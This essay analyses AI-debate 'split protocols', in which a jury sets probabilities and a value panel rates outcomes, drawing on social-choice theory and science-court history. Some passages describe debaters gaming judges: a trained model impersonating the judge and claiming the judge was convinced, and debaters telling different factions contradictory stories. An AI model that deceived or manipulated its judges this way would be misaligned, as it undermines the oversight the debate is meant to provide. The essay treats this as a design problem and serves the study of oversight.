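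The finding the panel accepts should also be a single probability rather than a range. *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (2025) studies people who hold a range of probabilities and leave two options unranked if the range does not settle which is better. Besides respect for unanimity, it requires that the group rank one option at least as high as another only if some member does. Under both conditions, a group can respect everyone's preferences only if its members share a single probability.

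For example, suppose everyone accepts that the chance of light enforcement is between 20% and 80%. An option gives the industry faction +3 under light enforcement and −1 under strict enforcement, and gives the safety faction the reverse. Each faction's expected utility could be anywhere from −0.2 to +2.2, so neither can say whether the option is better than doing nothing. But if the factions' utilities are weighted equally, the group's score is +1 under either kind of enforcement, so the group accepts the option.

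Letting panel members keep their own beliefs but hold them as ranges doesn't help much either. *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?* (2025) recounts an earlier result that a group that respects unanimity must exclude somebody if the ranges have no probability in common, as when the industry faction's range is 80% to 95% and the safety faction's is 5% to 20%.

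Panel members also might not accept the jury's finding. Mongin raises a related doubt, that people may find it meaningless to be asked what they would prefer if they held a different belief. Rating outcomes one state at a time is easier, but members who follow the instructions may still privately reject the jury's forecast. The verdict would then reflect the preferences they would have if they believed the forecast, and could overrule the ones they actually have.

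Experiments with AI judges give some reason to expect this. Carro and colleagues instructed Claude Sonnet 4 to hold a false general belief about a topic, then asked it about a specific claim. Its accuracy fell from 13% before reading a debate to 8% afterwards. Gemini 2.5 Pro improved under the same treatment, but only from 4% to 20%. These judges read arguments rather than a jury's finding, so the experiment does not show how they would respond to such a finding.

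### What a split protocol can promise

A split protocol cannot promise that:

- an option will win because every panel member prefers it, if the members judge it by their own beliefs;
- agreement among the panel members on both facts and values will protect them from being overruled;
- the jury's finding will affect the verdict;
- the faction weights are fair.

It can promise that:

- the verdict comes from one stated probability for each state and one stated set of utilities and weights, so anyone can check the calculation;
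- an option that every panel member prefers by the jury's probability will beat the alternative;
- an option will not win if every faction rates some other option higher in every state, whatever the panel members believe;
- if new evidence changes the probabilities, the decision-maker can recalculate the verdict without asking the panel again.

The second of these promises protects members' actual preferences only if they accept the jury's finding. The other promises do not depend on whether members accept it.

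### The whole-verdict vote

A whole-verdict vote never overrules a unanimous group, because it adds up the expected utilities members calculate from their own beliefs. Each of the two factions gives the licensing bill an expected utility of 0.6, so the bill's total is 1.2, which is higher than the 0 for no bill.

But no single probability lies behind the verdict, since at equal weights no forecast of enforcement could justify passing the bill. The members also know in advance that they will regret the decision as a group. If they hold the same vote again once enforcement is known, the total will be −2 whether enforcement is light or strict, and they will vote to repeal the bill.

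Such a group violates statewise dominance, the principle that an option with a better outcome in every state is the better option. Savage's theory includes much stronger requirements, but according to Mongin and Pivato, unanimity conflicts with rational group choice even when statewise dominance replaces the theory's central axiom.

### What debaters gain under each design

The two designs reward different kinds of argument. Let x be the industry faction's probability of light enforcement and y the safety faction's. With weights of one half, the whole-verdict vote gives the bill a score of

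½(4x − 3) + ½(1 − 4y) = 2(x − y) − 1.

The bill passes only if the industry faction's forecast is more than 50 percentage points above the safety faction's, whether or not either forecast is accurate. If a debate leads both factions to the same forecast, even a correct one, the score falls to −1.

The debater supporting the bill therefore gains by telling each faction that its favoured state is likely. This debater would tell the industry faction that regulators lack staff, and the safety faction that regulators are eager to prosecute. The opposing debater gains by telling each faction the opposite. If the factions hear the arguments separately, both debaters can contradict themselves without being caught. In a joint debate, each debater can point out the other's contradictions, although each faction may still believe the version it likes.

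There is some evidence that AI debaters adapt to their audience. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, four models chose which side of 145 subjective questions to defend after reading a description of the judge. They tended to choose the side that suited the judge over the one they had favoured earlier. But they were more persuasive when they defended their earlier view, so adapting to the judge may make debaters less persuasive. The experiment did not test whether a model would make contradictory factual claims to two audiences.

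In a split protocol, one jury hears the whole factual debate, so a debater cannot gain by telling each faction a different story about enforcement. The debater gains most by persuading whichever body is pivotal, meaning its answer could change the verdict. If the industry faction has 90% of the weight and the panel's ratings are settled, the bill passes only if the jury gives light enforcement a probability above about 81%, so both debaters would concentrate on the jury.

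At equal weights, only the panel is worth persuading, but persuading it can make the jury matter again. Suppose the debater supporting the bill convinces the safety faction that a lightly enforced licence is only slightly harmful, and the faction's rating rises from −3 to −0.5. The bill now scores +0.25 under light enforcement and still −1 under strict enforcement, so it passes if the jury puts the probability of light enforcement above 80%.

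If the pivotal body is also easy to mislead, debaters have a strong incentive to exploit its weaknesses. Kenton and colleagues trained a mathematics model without an opponent, and it used tricks such as impersonating the judge and writing that the judge was convinced. They also tested a weaker judge and let each solution's author reply to the critic. With that extra turn, the weaker judge was nearly as accurate as the stronger judge had been without it. A designer could give the debaters an additional rebuttal before whichever body is weaker. But mathematics has correct answers, so the result is better evidence for doing this with a jury than with a value panel.

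## Whether a unanimous panel should be obeyed

A split protocol will sometimes reject an option that every panel member prefers. This is a fault only if a decision-maker ought to follow a unanimous preference. Mongin (2015), in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, argued that a decision-maker has no such obligation when people agree on an option for conflicting reasons. Other economists and philosophers think agreement is enough, whatever the reasons for it.

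### Mongin's argument

Mongin calls a unanimous preference genuine if people also agree on their reasons for it, and spurious if they do not. In expected utility theory, a person's only reasons for preferring an option are how likely she thinks each state is and how good she thinks each outcome is. In the clearest case of spurious unanimity, two people disagree about both, as the industry and safety factions do in the licensing example.

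The argument concerns an observer, such as a policy-maker, who ranks options on behalf of a society. It has three premises.

1. The observer needs reasons for ranking the option that everyone prefers above the alternative.

2. The bare fact that people prefer an option is not a reason.

3. The observer may use only people's preferences and their reasons for those preferences.

The observer's reasons must therefore come from the people's own reasons. If these conflict, the observer would need a further principle to choose between them, and the premises do not include one. Spurious unanimity thus gives the observer no reason to endorse or reject the option.

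Mongin's example is a bridge between a poor, traditional country and a rich, fast-growing neighbour. An international organisation will pay for the bridge if the people of the poor country want it. One group expects a flood of foreign goods and people, and hopes this will end the old way of life. The other group expects only a little extra traffic, which will make life more convenient and leave the old ways intact. Everyone wants the bridge, but Mongin thinks their agreement gives the organisation no case for funding it.

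Mongin defends the premise about bare preferences by comparing them with tastes. A person's preference for reading over exercise does not show that she ought to read, and it gives her no claim to more public money for libraries. He sees no reason why this should change when everyone shares the taste.

The argument covers fewer cases than his definition of spurious unanimity. If one villager wants a bridge to reach a hospital and another wants it to reach a market, their reasons differ, but an observer can accept both. The argument works only when accepting one person's reasons means rejecting another's, as in the licensing example. An observer who thinks light enforcement is likely must think the safety faction is mistaken to support the bill.

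Mongin also applies the argument to cases where nobody disagrees about the facts. Suppose everyone knows that the bridge will end the traditional way of life and make the poor more comfortable. One group welcomes the end of tradition but dislikes making the poor more comfortable, because comfortable people make more political demands. The other group wants the poor to be comfortable but regrets the loss of tradition. Each group thinks the gain outweighs the loss, so both want the bridge. Mongin denies that the observer should endorse their shared preference.

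A split protocol would build this bridge, because both groups give it a higher utility than no bridge. A designer who relies on Mongin to justify overruling the panel about enforcement must therefore explain why the panel's agreement counts once the facts are settled. The designer could answer that both groups will get what they expect from the bridge, whereas the licensing bill is certain to disappoint one faction. But Mongin's argument is based only on people's reasons, not on how they will fare.

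### When people agree on everything and are still wrong

Even genuine unanimity can mislead an observer if people have private information. In another of Mongin's examples, two people each draw a ball from an urn that contains a few white balls and many black ones, then put it back. Neither sees the other's draw. The observer asks each of them how likely it is that the total number of white balls drawn is even (zero or two).

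Suppose two people each draw a ball without seeing the other's, and a tenth of the balls are white. Someone who draws a white ball gives a 10% chance that the total number of white balls drawn is even, because the other person would also have to draw white. Someone who draws a black ball gives it 90%. If both people answer 10%, an observer can infer that both drew white, so the total must be even. The two people have the same beliefs about the total and the same desire for money, and both would refuse a bet that it is even, but the observer should take the bet.

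The problem disappears once the two people hear each other's answers, since each can then make the same inference. This is a reason to ask for a panel's opinion after a debate, when members have heard each other's evidence.

### The duel and the panel of experts

Gilboa and colleagues offer a starker example than the bridge. Two gentlemen have agreed to fight a duel, although either can back out. Each gives winning a utility of 1, no duel a utility of 0, and losing, which is fatal, a utility of −5. Each is 85% sure that he will win, so each expects

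0.85 × 1 + 0.15 × (−5) = +0.10

and prefers to fight. But whoever wins, one man gets 1 and the other gets −5, an average of −2. A man needs more than a five-in-six chance of winning to expect any gain, and two men cannot both have that chance. If they shared a forecast, at least one of them would back out.

Gilboa and colleagues claim only that society should not use the men's agreement to justify the duel, not that someone should stop it. Permitting a duel differs from organising one, and passing a law is closer to organising one, because officials must enforce the law and people who never agreed to it must obey it.

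The duel example is persuasive partly because the loser dies. Few people would object if the two men made an equally misguided bet on a horse race, even though they could not both be right about the odds. So the example may show that the stakes matter as well as the conflict of beliefs.

Raiffa's panel of experts can unanimously choose an option that loses once their opinions are averaged. This case raises a different issue because the experts are only advising a client. According to Gilboa and colleagues, Raiffa thought the client should follow the averages.

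Suppose the two factions in the licensing example are consultants to a legislator. Both recommend the bill, although it fails on their averaged forecasts and ratings. The consultants will not live with the consequences, so the legislator does not wrong them by rejecting their advice. She also has good reason to doubt it, because each consultant thinks the other's recommendation rests on a bad forecast. Overruling the two duellists is harder to defend, because they are deciding about their own lives.

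### What authority a value panel has

Much of unanimity's appeal comes from democracy. If all the citizens want a law, nobody else seems entitled to refuse it. Mongin thinks this confuses the Pareto principle with democratic sovereignty, which holds that political decisions are legitimate only if they originate in the people. The people may make these decisions themselves or appoint legislators who answer to them.

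One of the two principles can apply without the other because people do not always vote for what they prefer. Voters might elect a president unanimously even though some of them preferred another candidate and voted strategically. Democratic sovereignty makes that result legitimate, but the Pareto principle does not apply because the voters' preferences were not unanimous.

A value panel has little sovereignty in this sense. Its members rate outcomes, but nobody asks them whether the bill should pass. The protocol applies the Pareto principle only to their ratings. A whole-verdict vote gives members much more control over the decision.

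A legislature could give the protocol democratic authority by adopting it in advance, knowing that it might produce unwelcome verdicts, and by keeping the power to overturn them. Without such a mandate, a small appointed panel cannot claim to speak for the people, even when it is unanimous. Mongin suspects that spurious agreement creates some difficulty for democratic sovereignty, but not enough to call it into question. His argument therefore does not justify letting an AI debate annul a law that an elected legislature has passed unanimously.

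He also distinguishes the Pareto principle from a principle about welfare, which recommends an option if it would make everyone better off. A smoker may prefer to keep smoking even though stopping would be better for her. Mongin thinks the welfare principle deserves serious consideration, but it does not support the duel, because the duel cannot make both men better off.

### Decisions built from separate criteria

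A group can contradict its members' unanimous view even without calculating expected utility. Nehring (2005), in *The (Im)Possibility of a Paretian Rational*, describes three judges deciding whether a defendant owes damages. The law requires damages only if the defendant had a duty of care, was negligent and caused harm.

| | Duty of care | Negligence | Causation | Damages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
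| Judge 1 | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Judge 2 | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Judge 3 | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Majority on each criterion | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

All three judges would deny damages, but if they vote on one criterion at a time, the court awards damages. In this case, the court could avoid the conflict by requiring all three to agree on each criterion.

Other decision rules have no such remedy. Suppose a committee of three funds a project if it meets at least two of four criteria, and decides by majority vote whether it meets each one. All three members think the project meets the first criterion, and each thinks it also meets a different one of the other three. Every member would fund the project, but the committee rejects it because only the first criterion gets a majority. Now suppose a criterion needs only one vote to pass. If each member thinks the project meets just one criterion,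 and each picks a different one, all three would reject the project, but the committee funds it because three criteria pass.

Nehring considers groups that answer yes or no on each criterion separately, under decision rules where an extra yes never counts against an option. He proves that if the decision depends on at least five criteria, and none of them is necessary or sufficient by itself, then every method except a dictatorial one can contradict a unanimous verdict.

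He also proves that a conflict is possible whenever two criteria are assigned to bodies with no member in common, as they are in a split protocol. Suppose a juror decides whether a programme would work, and a panel member decides whether it would be worth the cost if it did. The juror thinks it would work but would not be worth the cost, and the panel member thinks it would be worth the cost but would not work. Both oppose the programme, but the protocol adopts it because each answers yes to the question they were assigned.

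*How perspective-based aggregation undermines the Pareto principle* (Sher, 2020) extends Mongin's argument from people's reasons to their wider perspectives. Sher argues that people often form a preference by weighing several criteria, and that a society which considers those criteria directly will naturally violate the Pareto principle.

The figures from the licensing example can illustrate this if the probabilities are replaced with importance weights. One person gives growth 90% of the importance and fairness 10%, and rates a policy +1 for growth and −3 for fairness. Another gives fairness 90% and growth 10%, and rates the policy +1 for fairness and −3 for growth. Both give it an overall rating of +0.6. But its average rating is −1 on each criterion, so a society that first averaged people's ratings on each criterion would reject it.

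If the value debate has the panel rate growth, fairness and safety separately, the panel could contradict its members' unanimous view even after everyone has accepted the jury's forecast. Asking each faction for one overall utility per outcome avoids this problem but reveals less about the members' reasons.

### Partners and trustees

Nehring thinks that whether a group should override unanimity depends on whether its members are deciding for themselves or for someone else.

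Two business partners are considering an investment that repays ten times its cost if two independent events both occur, and nothing otherwise. The first partner gives one event a 90% chance and the other 10%. The second partner reverses these figures. Each therefore puts the chance of success at 9%, expects to get back 90 cents for every dollar, and wants to decline. Averaging their forecasts gives each event a 50% chance and the investment a 25% chance, for an expected return of $2.50 per dollar. The partners have the same goal, so the conflict between their shared decision and the averaged forecast comes entirely from their beliefs about the facts.

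Nehring thinks the partners should decline. He assumes that they have finished deliberating and know each other's opinions, so neither has anything left to learn from the other. Telling them to invest would mean telling each to act on a forecast that both reject. He gives two reasons against this: rational people can disagree without either being at fault, and people have a right to make mistakes in their own affairs.

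Now suppose they are trustees investing money for a child. Their preferences matter only as information about what would be good for the child, and a right to make one's own mistakes does not extend to someone else's money. Nehring argues that the trustees may then follow the group's calculation. Since the two events are independent, the relevant evidence is what both trustees think about each event, and it should not matter that each trustee is pessimistic about a different one.

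Nehring acknowledges an odd consequence of this view. Either trustee, acting alone with the same information, would be right to decline, but together they should invest. The result also depends on how they combine their forecasts. If they take the square root of the product of their forecasts for each event, they get 30% for each and 9% for the investment, and the conflict disappears.

### The case for obeying unanimity

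The economist Darrell Duffie defends unanimity on grounds of consent. In *Challenges to a Policy Treatment of Speculative Trading* (2014), he asks why the state should stop two investors from betting against each other when both know they are trading only because their beliefs differ and nobody else will suffer. Each expects to gain, and economists usually treat that as a compelling case for allowing a trade. If one investor thinks the market is in a bubble and others disagree, there may be no statistical test to settle who is right. Duffie makes an exception for trades that could harm third parties, for example by bringing down important banks, and is more open to regulating people with a demonstrable gambling addiction.

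Duffie also challenges the idea that beliefs need more supervision than tastes. Regulators allow trades motivated by different appetites for risk, and he regards beliefs and tastes alike as part of personal preference. Choices alone often cannot separate the two, as Mongin's work on state-dependent utilities also showed. But evidence can count against a forecast of enforcement in a way that it cannot count against an appetite for risk, and the case for a factual jury depends on this difference.

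Crès and Tvede (2018), in *Regulation of trades based on differences in beliefs*, give a more formal defence. They propose three conditions for a consistent regulator:

- it allows any trade that benefits everyone involved if they all have the same beliefs;
- if it allows several such trades separately, it allows them together;
- if it allows two unrelated trades together, it allows each of them separately.

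They prove that the only regulator meeting all three conditions is one that allows every trade its participants want. In their example, people bet on whether oil will cost more than $100 in a year. Ann thinks a high price is likely, and Bill thinks it is unlikely. Ann could bet on a high price with Cai, who shares her forecast but wants insurance against a low price. Bill could bet on a low price with Djal, who shares his forecast but wants insurance against a high price. The regulator must allow both trades, separately and together. But everyone would end up with the same money if Ann had bet with Bill and Cai had traded with Djal. The regulator has therefore allowed that combination too, and must allow Ann and Bill's bet by itself.

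A regulator could object that it matters who trades with whom. It approved the original trades because the partners shared a forecast, and Ann and Bill do not share one. Crès and Tvede also assume that the regulator has no information about which state is likely, and they accept that such information could justify banning even trades between people who agree. A split protocol has a factual jury to provide that information, so their theorem does not show that the jury must defer to the panel.

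Legal and political philosophers have defended agreement without shared reasons as valuable in itself. Sunstein (1995) argues in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* that people in legal disputes often agree on a result without agreeing on fundamental principles, and that this promotes stability and mutual respect. But the people he describes do agree on narrow, low-level explanations for the result. The licensing factions disagree even at that level, because they expect the same regulator to behave in opposite ways.

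Vallier (2010), in *Convergence and Consensus in Public Reason*, asks what can justify state coercion. On the consensus view, only reasons that citizens share can justify it. Vallier defends the convergence view, on which each citizen may have a different reason for accepting it. *Convergence Justifications Within Political Liberalism* presents the principle that a coercive law is justified only if every reasonable citizen has reason to accept it, and bases this requirement on respect for persons. On the convergence view, a unanimous panel could satisfy this principle even if its members' values conflict.

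It is less clear that conflicting forecasts could. The *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* review of Vallier's *Liberal Politics and Public Faith* explains that a reason must make sense by its holder's own standards, which Vallier judges for moderately idealised citizens. A religious reason can survive such idealisation, but the safety faction's reason for supporting the bill might not if better information about the regulator would lead its members to expect light enforcement.

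The principle also limits when the state may impose a law, but doesn't determine when it must pass one. Rejecting the licensing bill leaves everyone as they were. But the split protocol can also impose a law that everyone opposes. If the signs in the licensing example are reversed, each faction loses 1 under the enforcement it expects and gains 3 under the other. Each faction then expects to lose 0.6, but the law passes because it scores +1 under either kind of enforcement.

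An official who imposed this law could claim that people were mistaken about their own interests. If the jury gave light enforcement a 50% chance, each faction would gain 1 on average according to that forecast. Nehring's charge of paternalism is strongest here, because the official both overrides everyone's judgment and makes them live with the result. A designer could guard against this by letting a unanimous panel veto a new law but not impose one.

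Gilboa and colleagues worry that if people came to believe that no fair way of combining beliefs and values exists, a president or ruling party might feel excused from representing anyone but its own supporters. They respond that the impossibility theorems depend on respecting spurious unanimity, so a government cannot use them to justify ignoring minorities.

### Which debate questions call for obedience

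The case for obeying the panel is strongest when its members have already heard the evidence, each has consented, and they alone will bear the consequences, and weakest when they are acting for others.

| Question for the debate | Who bears the consequences | Should a unanimous preference settle it? |
|---|---|---|
| Where should two friends go on vacation? | The friends | Yes |
| Should two partners invest their own money? | The partners | Yes |
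| Should trustees invest a child's money? | The child | No |
| Should a court award damages? | The parties to the case | No |
| Should a legislature pass the licensing bill? | Firms, their customers and the public | Only if everyone affected has a say |

The licensing bill is a mixed case because the industry faction has its own profits at stake, while the safety faction may be speaking for people who are not on the panel. Customers will suffer if a lightly enforced licence misleads them about dangerous firms, even though the whole panel wanted the bill. Their interests give the legislature a reason to consult the factual jury, but the jury's forecast may be no better than the panel's. A jury with a poor record on similar questions would have a weak claim to overrule the panel.

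## Whether factual and value questions can be kept apart

Jurors are justified in overruling the panel only if they are answering a question of fact. If their values affect their probabilities, the split protocol gives extra political influence to people whom the designer chose for their knowledge. The reverse problem arises when panel members base their ratings partly on forecasts that the jury never examined.

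*AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, by Geoffrey Irving and Amanda Askell, argues that nobody can cleanly separate facts from values when building machine-learning models of what people want. A rule that mentions gender, for example, works only as well as the system recognises gender. Several commercial classifiers with an error rate of 1% on white men failed on black women up to 34% of the time. People could agree completely on the values behind such a rule and still get unjust results because of such factual errors. The paper also describes training AI systems on people's ratings of what is "better or worse". Such a system would learn to favour both "rain falls from clouds" and "rain is good for plants", and the ratings would not reveal how much of each preference came from knowledge and how much from values.

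A split protocol may not need to separate facts from values completely. *Separating Disputes over Facts from Disputes over Values*, by the sociologist Allan Mazur with Marino and Becker, proposed a lower standard. A factual statement can contain values if all the contending groups share them, or if they are too subtle to affect a practical decision. By this standard, "How many cancers a year will the power plant cause?" is a factual question, and "How many should we accept in exchange for the electricity?" is a question of value.

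### The choice and wording of states

The designer has to decide where light enforcement ends and strict enforcement begins. Suppose the jury thinks there is a 45% chance that inspectors will visit few firms, a 35% chance that they will visit a moderate number, and a 20% chance that they will visit most. The chance of light enforcement is then 80% if the designer counts the middle case as light, and 45% if the designer counts it as strict. If the panel is made up entirely of the industry faction and its members rate the labels without seeing the definitions, the bill is worth +0.2 to them under the first definition and −1.2 under the second. The designer can therefore change the verdict without anyone making a false statement.

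US Vice President Al Gore's 1993 review of government dismissed the idea of a science court partly on the grounds that defining a problem is "often subjective and frequently laden with political considerations". Kantrowitz (1995) quotes this passage in *The Separation of Facts and Values* and replies that people can separate facts and values better if they try. He suspects that Gore did not want to.

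Debaters who influence the wording can also make their claims almost impossible to refute. Mazur, Marino and Becker describe a scientist who opposed supersonic aircraft and wanted a science court to consider whether their exhaust would reduce the ozone layer by "up to 20 percent". Even a tiny reduction would confirm that claim. Their other example is an imaginary campaign against apple juice. To reject the claim that the juice is harmful, judges would need evidence that it has no effect on any illness. They could never have that much evidence, so their report would cast doubt on a harmless drink.

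Some words describe and evaluate at the same time. Someone who calls enforcement "adequate" is describing the number of inspections and also judging that number to be high enough. The designer can often replace such words with something measurable.

| Claim put to the jury | Problem | A version the jury could assess |
|---|---|---|
| The regulator could enforce the law strictly | Almost no evidence could refute it | Inspectors will visit at least half of licensed firms in the first year |
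| Enforcement will be adequate | Jurors must decide how much is enough | The regulator will investigate at least 80% of reported accidents |
| Small firms will probably suffer | "Probably" and "suffer" have no clear threshold | At least a tenth of small firms will close within two years |

Some words make factual and value questions hard to separate. Counting hours or wages can't settle whether an employer exploits its workers, because people apply the word "exploit" partly by judging the employer's conduct. The designer can leave such words to the value panel by describing what the employer does and letting the panel's members decide how bad it is.

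### How much evidence is enough

According to the argument from inductive risk, experts must make value judgments when they decide whether there is enough evidence for a claim. The philosopher Richard Rudner gave it its classic form in 1953. Douglas defends a version with three premises in *The Role of Values in Expert Reasoning*.

1. Evidence never removes all uncertainty about an empirical claim, so an expert must judge which of the remaining uncertainties are acceptable.

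2. People treat experts' claims as authoritative and act on them.

3. Everyone has a responsibility to consider the foreseeable consequences of their actions, and making a claim is an action.

So an expert should consider what would happen if the claim were wrong. Douglas compares the expert to someone deciding whether to shout "Fire!" in a building. People can be injured rushing out after a false alarm, but waiting too long for better evidence is also dangerous.

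The argument clearly applies to a jury that has to give a finding instead of a probability. Suppose a juror must declare that enforcement will be either light or strict. Wrongly declaring it light would do an amount of harm L, and wrongly declaring it strict would do an amount of harm S. If she thinks light enforcement has probability p, the expected harm is (1 − p)L from declaring it light and pS from declaring it strict. The first is smaller when

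p > L/(L + S).

A juror can make the mistake of declaring enforcement light when it is not, or of failing to declare it light when it is. If she considers the two mistakes equally bad, she needs a probability above 50% to declare enforcement light. A juror who considers the first mistake three times as bad needs a probability above 75%. If both jurors believe that light enforcement is 70% likely, they will give opposite findings, although they agree about the facts.

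The philosopher Richard Jeffrey replied in 1956 that scientists need not accept or reject hypotheses, because they can report probabilities and let the decision-maker weigh the consequences of error. In a split protocol, likewise, both jurors report 70%, and the panel's utilities determine how bad each error would be.

Rudner had already considered this answer. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability has accepted the claim that the evidence supports it, and might be wrong about that. A juror's confidence depends on earlier decisions about the evidence. Values can affect those decisions, so the problem remains even if she says she is only stating how confident she is.

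*Science Courts, Evidentiary Procedures and Mixed Science-Policy Decisions* (Cranor, 1993) gives examples from the regulation of cancer-causing chemicals. Scientists have to decide how much weight to give studies that find an effect and studies that don't, which animal tumours count as evidence of a danger to people, and what cut-off to use for statistical significance. At the usual 0.05, a result with a p-value of 0.06 counts as no finding, even though it may be good evidence of harm. Researchers set demanding standards because a false discovery would mislead later research, but public health agencies have more reason to worry about missing a real danger.

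Cranor considers more neutral reports, such as a simple count of tumours in exposed and unexposed animals, but he thinks they would be of little use in public debate. A split protocol partly avoids this difficulty, because a formula can use a probability that the public would struggle to interpret. But the formula needs the probability that a chemical causes cancer in people, which a tumour count does not provide, so the jurors still have to decide what the animal evidence means for humans.

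Douglas wants experts to use values only to weigh the importance of uncertainty. If jurors did this when choosing their probabilities, the protocol would count the same harm twice. Suppose the panel consists entirely of the industry faction and a juror believes light enforcement is 80% likely. The bill is worth 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−3) = +0.2, so it passes. If she lowers her answer to 70% because she worries about the damage from strict enforcement, the bill is worth −0.2 and fails. But the panel already counted that damage when it rated strict enforcement at −3.

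Jurors should therefore report what they believe and leave the consequences to the panel. Douglas's argument still applies to the conventions jurors use to interpret evidence. The designer can ask jurors to state these conventions, so others can see whether different conventions would change the verdict.

### Ratings that contain forecasts

Panel members are supposed to take each state as given, but a short description of a state leaves open some of what will follow. Strict enforcement might mean frequent inspections, which the industry faction rates at −1, or factory closures, which it rates at −5. To give strict enforcement a single rating, a member must guess how likely each is. If she thinks they are equally likely, she will answer −3.

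Suppose the jury would have put the chance of closures under strict enforcement at only 10%, but was never asked. With that forecast, the rating would be 0.9 × (−1) + 0.1 × (−5) = −1.4. If the whole panel belongs to the industry faction and light enforcement is 70% likely, the bill is worth −0.2 with the original rating and +0.28 with the new one. The protocol ignores the members' private beliefs about whether enforcement will be strict, but their untested forecast of closures still decides the verdict.

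The designer can fix this example by dividing strict enforcement into two states, one with closures and one without. But each additional yes-or-no uncertainty can double the number of states. Five can produce 32 states, and a faction judging three options would then have to give 96 ratings. Mazur's standard suggests that the designer can leave a forecast inside the ratings if the factions agree on it or if it is too minor to affect the verdict.

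### A safety case that excludes value judgments

UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, avoided most of these difficulties by excluding questions that involve value judgments from its 2025 sketch of a safety case based on debate. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The sketch covers an AI system that does AI research inside the company that built it, handling conceptual and empirical questions that would typically take people 5 to 15 days of work. UK AISI argues that errors would do limited damage in this setting partly because people should have less systematic bias on questions that don't involve value judgments.

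Some evaluation remains even here. One sample question is about what structure is "appropriate" for storing context, and the sketch suggests debating whether a research paper is "informative". These questions meet Mazur's standard because the people involved probably want much the same things from a research tool, but the question of whether to pass the licensing bill does not meet it. The sketch therefore supports using debate for the factual half of a split protocol, at least in research, but its argument does not extend to the value panel.

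### The science court

People have tried to separate facts from values in real disputes, with mixed success. In 1967, Kantrowitz proposed what became the science court, and the 1976 task force turned the idea into a detailed plan. Scientists on each side would list their factual claims. A referee would identify the claims that both sides accepted and try to resolve the others by rewording them. The two sides would then argue over the remaining claims and cross-examine each other before judges from neighbouring scientific fields.

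In *The Science Court*, Mazur (1993) recalls that about 250 people attended a meeting on the plan in Leesburg, Virginia. By January 1977 the leaders of the main US scientific societies had endorsed a trial. The plan faded after Jimmy Carter became president that month, because his administration had other priorities.

Kantrowitz later held smaller hearings at universities on the health effects of chemicals leaking at Love Canal in New York State and on the "Star Wars" missile defence programme. Mazur reports that separating facts from policy was never a serious problem. Participants could discuss whether the chemicals had made residents ill without first agreeing on what the government should do for them. But Mazur helped to design the procedure, and the hearings resembled college seminars. They did not test whether participants' policy views influenced their factual conclusions.

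Mazur also found that the opposing experts disagreed about fewer facts than expected, and that nobody had the data to settle those disagreements. He concluded that the court did not need judges, because a referee could list which facts were agreed and which were disputed. A split protocol could use a referee in the same way, but it would still need a jury, because the formula requires a probability for every state. Jurors can give one even when the evidence is too weak for a finding. However, weak evidence also leaves more room for the conventions that Cranor describes, so the jurors' values may matter most on the questions where a jury is most necessary.

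### Disputes over power lines

In the 1970s Mazur tested the referee's role in a dispute over high-voltage power lines in New York State. Andrew Marino and Robert Becker, who worked at a hospital in Syracuse, had warned that the lines' electromagnetic fields might harm people. Four other experts thought the fields were not hazardous. The two sides had been in the dispute for three years with almost no direct contact.

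Marino and Becker's first list claimed that the fields can cause biological effects in people, that they are likely to do so, and that nobody can show that these effects are harmless. Most of the other experts objected that the list was vague and untestable. Marino and Becker then wrote a more specific version. It predicted that people exposed to the field of a 765-kilovolt line for as little as five years would be more likely than unexposed people to differ in growth, stress, behaviour, and heart and nervous system function. It gave measures for each, such as height, blood pressure and reaction time.

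Two of the four experts found the new list specific enough to disagree with. A third thought it was almost impossible to judge, partly because Marino and Becker could always suggest more measures if the first ones showed no difference. The fourth did not comment. The exchange also cleared up a misunderstanding, since one expert denied holding the view Marino and Becker had attributed to him.

Mazur, Marino and Becker call the attempt largely successful. Two of the three were parties to the dispute, although Mazur says he acted independently of them at the time. The revised list removed a value judgment by predicting differences between groups without calling them hazards. But it left out how large the differences would be. A value panel could not rate slower reactions without knowing whether the delay was a thousandth of a second or half a second, so a claim precise enough for a jury to decide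 may still be too vague for a panel to rate.

The experiment went no further because the experts who considered the lines safe did not want to take part in a science court. One thought that a hearing might give Marino's arguments undeserved credibility. Mazur noticed in all the trials that the side losing the policy fight wanted a hearing, while the winning side had to be persuaded. AI debaters will argue when instructed to, but a faction that expects to lose before the jury could still reject the procedure. The designer should get the factions' consent before any of them can predict the result.

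Minnesota came closer to holding a science court with a real decision at stake. In 1977 Governor Rudy Perpich tried to use one to settle a dispute over a power line across the west of the state, but the court never met. Health was only one issue in these disputes. Farmers objected to the forced purchase of their land, and other opponents distrusted the power companies or feared that the lines would encourage nuclear power. In Minnesota, some protesters destroyed property and fought the National Guard.

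A finding about health would not have answered most of these objections. In a split protocol, the value panel could consider them, but only if the outcome descriptions mentioned them. If a designer described the outcomes only in terms of illness, members who cared about farmers' property rights could not express this in their ratings. The science court has since returned to Minnesota in a milder form. The University of Minnesota's *Science Court Mission* describes an honours seminar that adapts the American jury system to controversial public issues.

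### The Denver police ammunition study

The clearest success involved both facts and values. *Kenneth R. Hammond's contributions to the study of judgment and decision making* (Dhami and Mumpower, 2018) describes how the psychologists Kenneth Hammond and Leonard Adelman helped settle a dispute in Denver. In 1974 the city's police wanted to replace their standard bullets with hollow-point ones, which they considered better at stopping an armed person from firing back. Civil liberties and minority groups objected that these were outlawed "dum-dum" bullets that would cause worse injuries. Both sides recruited ballistics experts and argued for or against particular bullets, which confused what a bullet should do with what each bullet did.

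Hammond and Adelman first asked policy-makers which effects of a bullet mattered. The policy-makers named three: how well it stops someone, how likely it is to cause serious injury, and how likely it is to harm bystanders. Ballistics experts then rated each bullet on these effects without having to say which bullet they would choose. The researchers combined the ratings, weighting the three effects equally. The bullet they recommended stopped people better than the existing one, was less likely to injure them, and was less of a threat to bystanders. The police and the city council accepted it.

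The order of work is a good model for a split protocol because the people responsible for values decided what the experts should measure. But the study was an easy test of the formula, since the recommended bullet was better than the old one on all three effects and would have beaten it with any positive weights. The weights could matter only in choosing between new bullets. In the licensing example, the bill is better for one faction and worse for the other in every state, so the decision depends on the weights.

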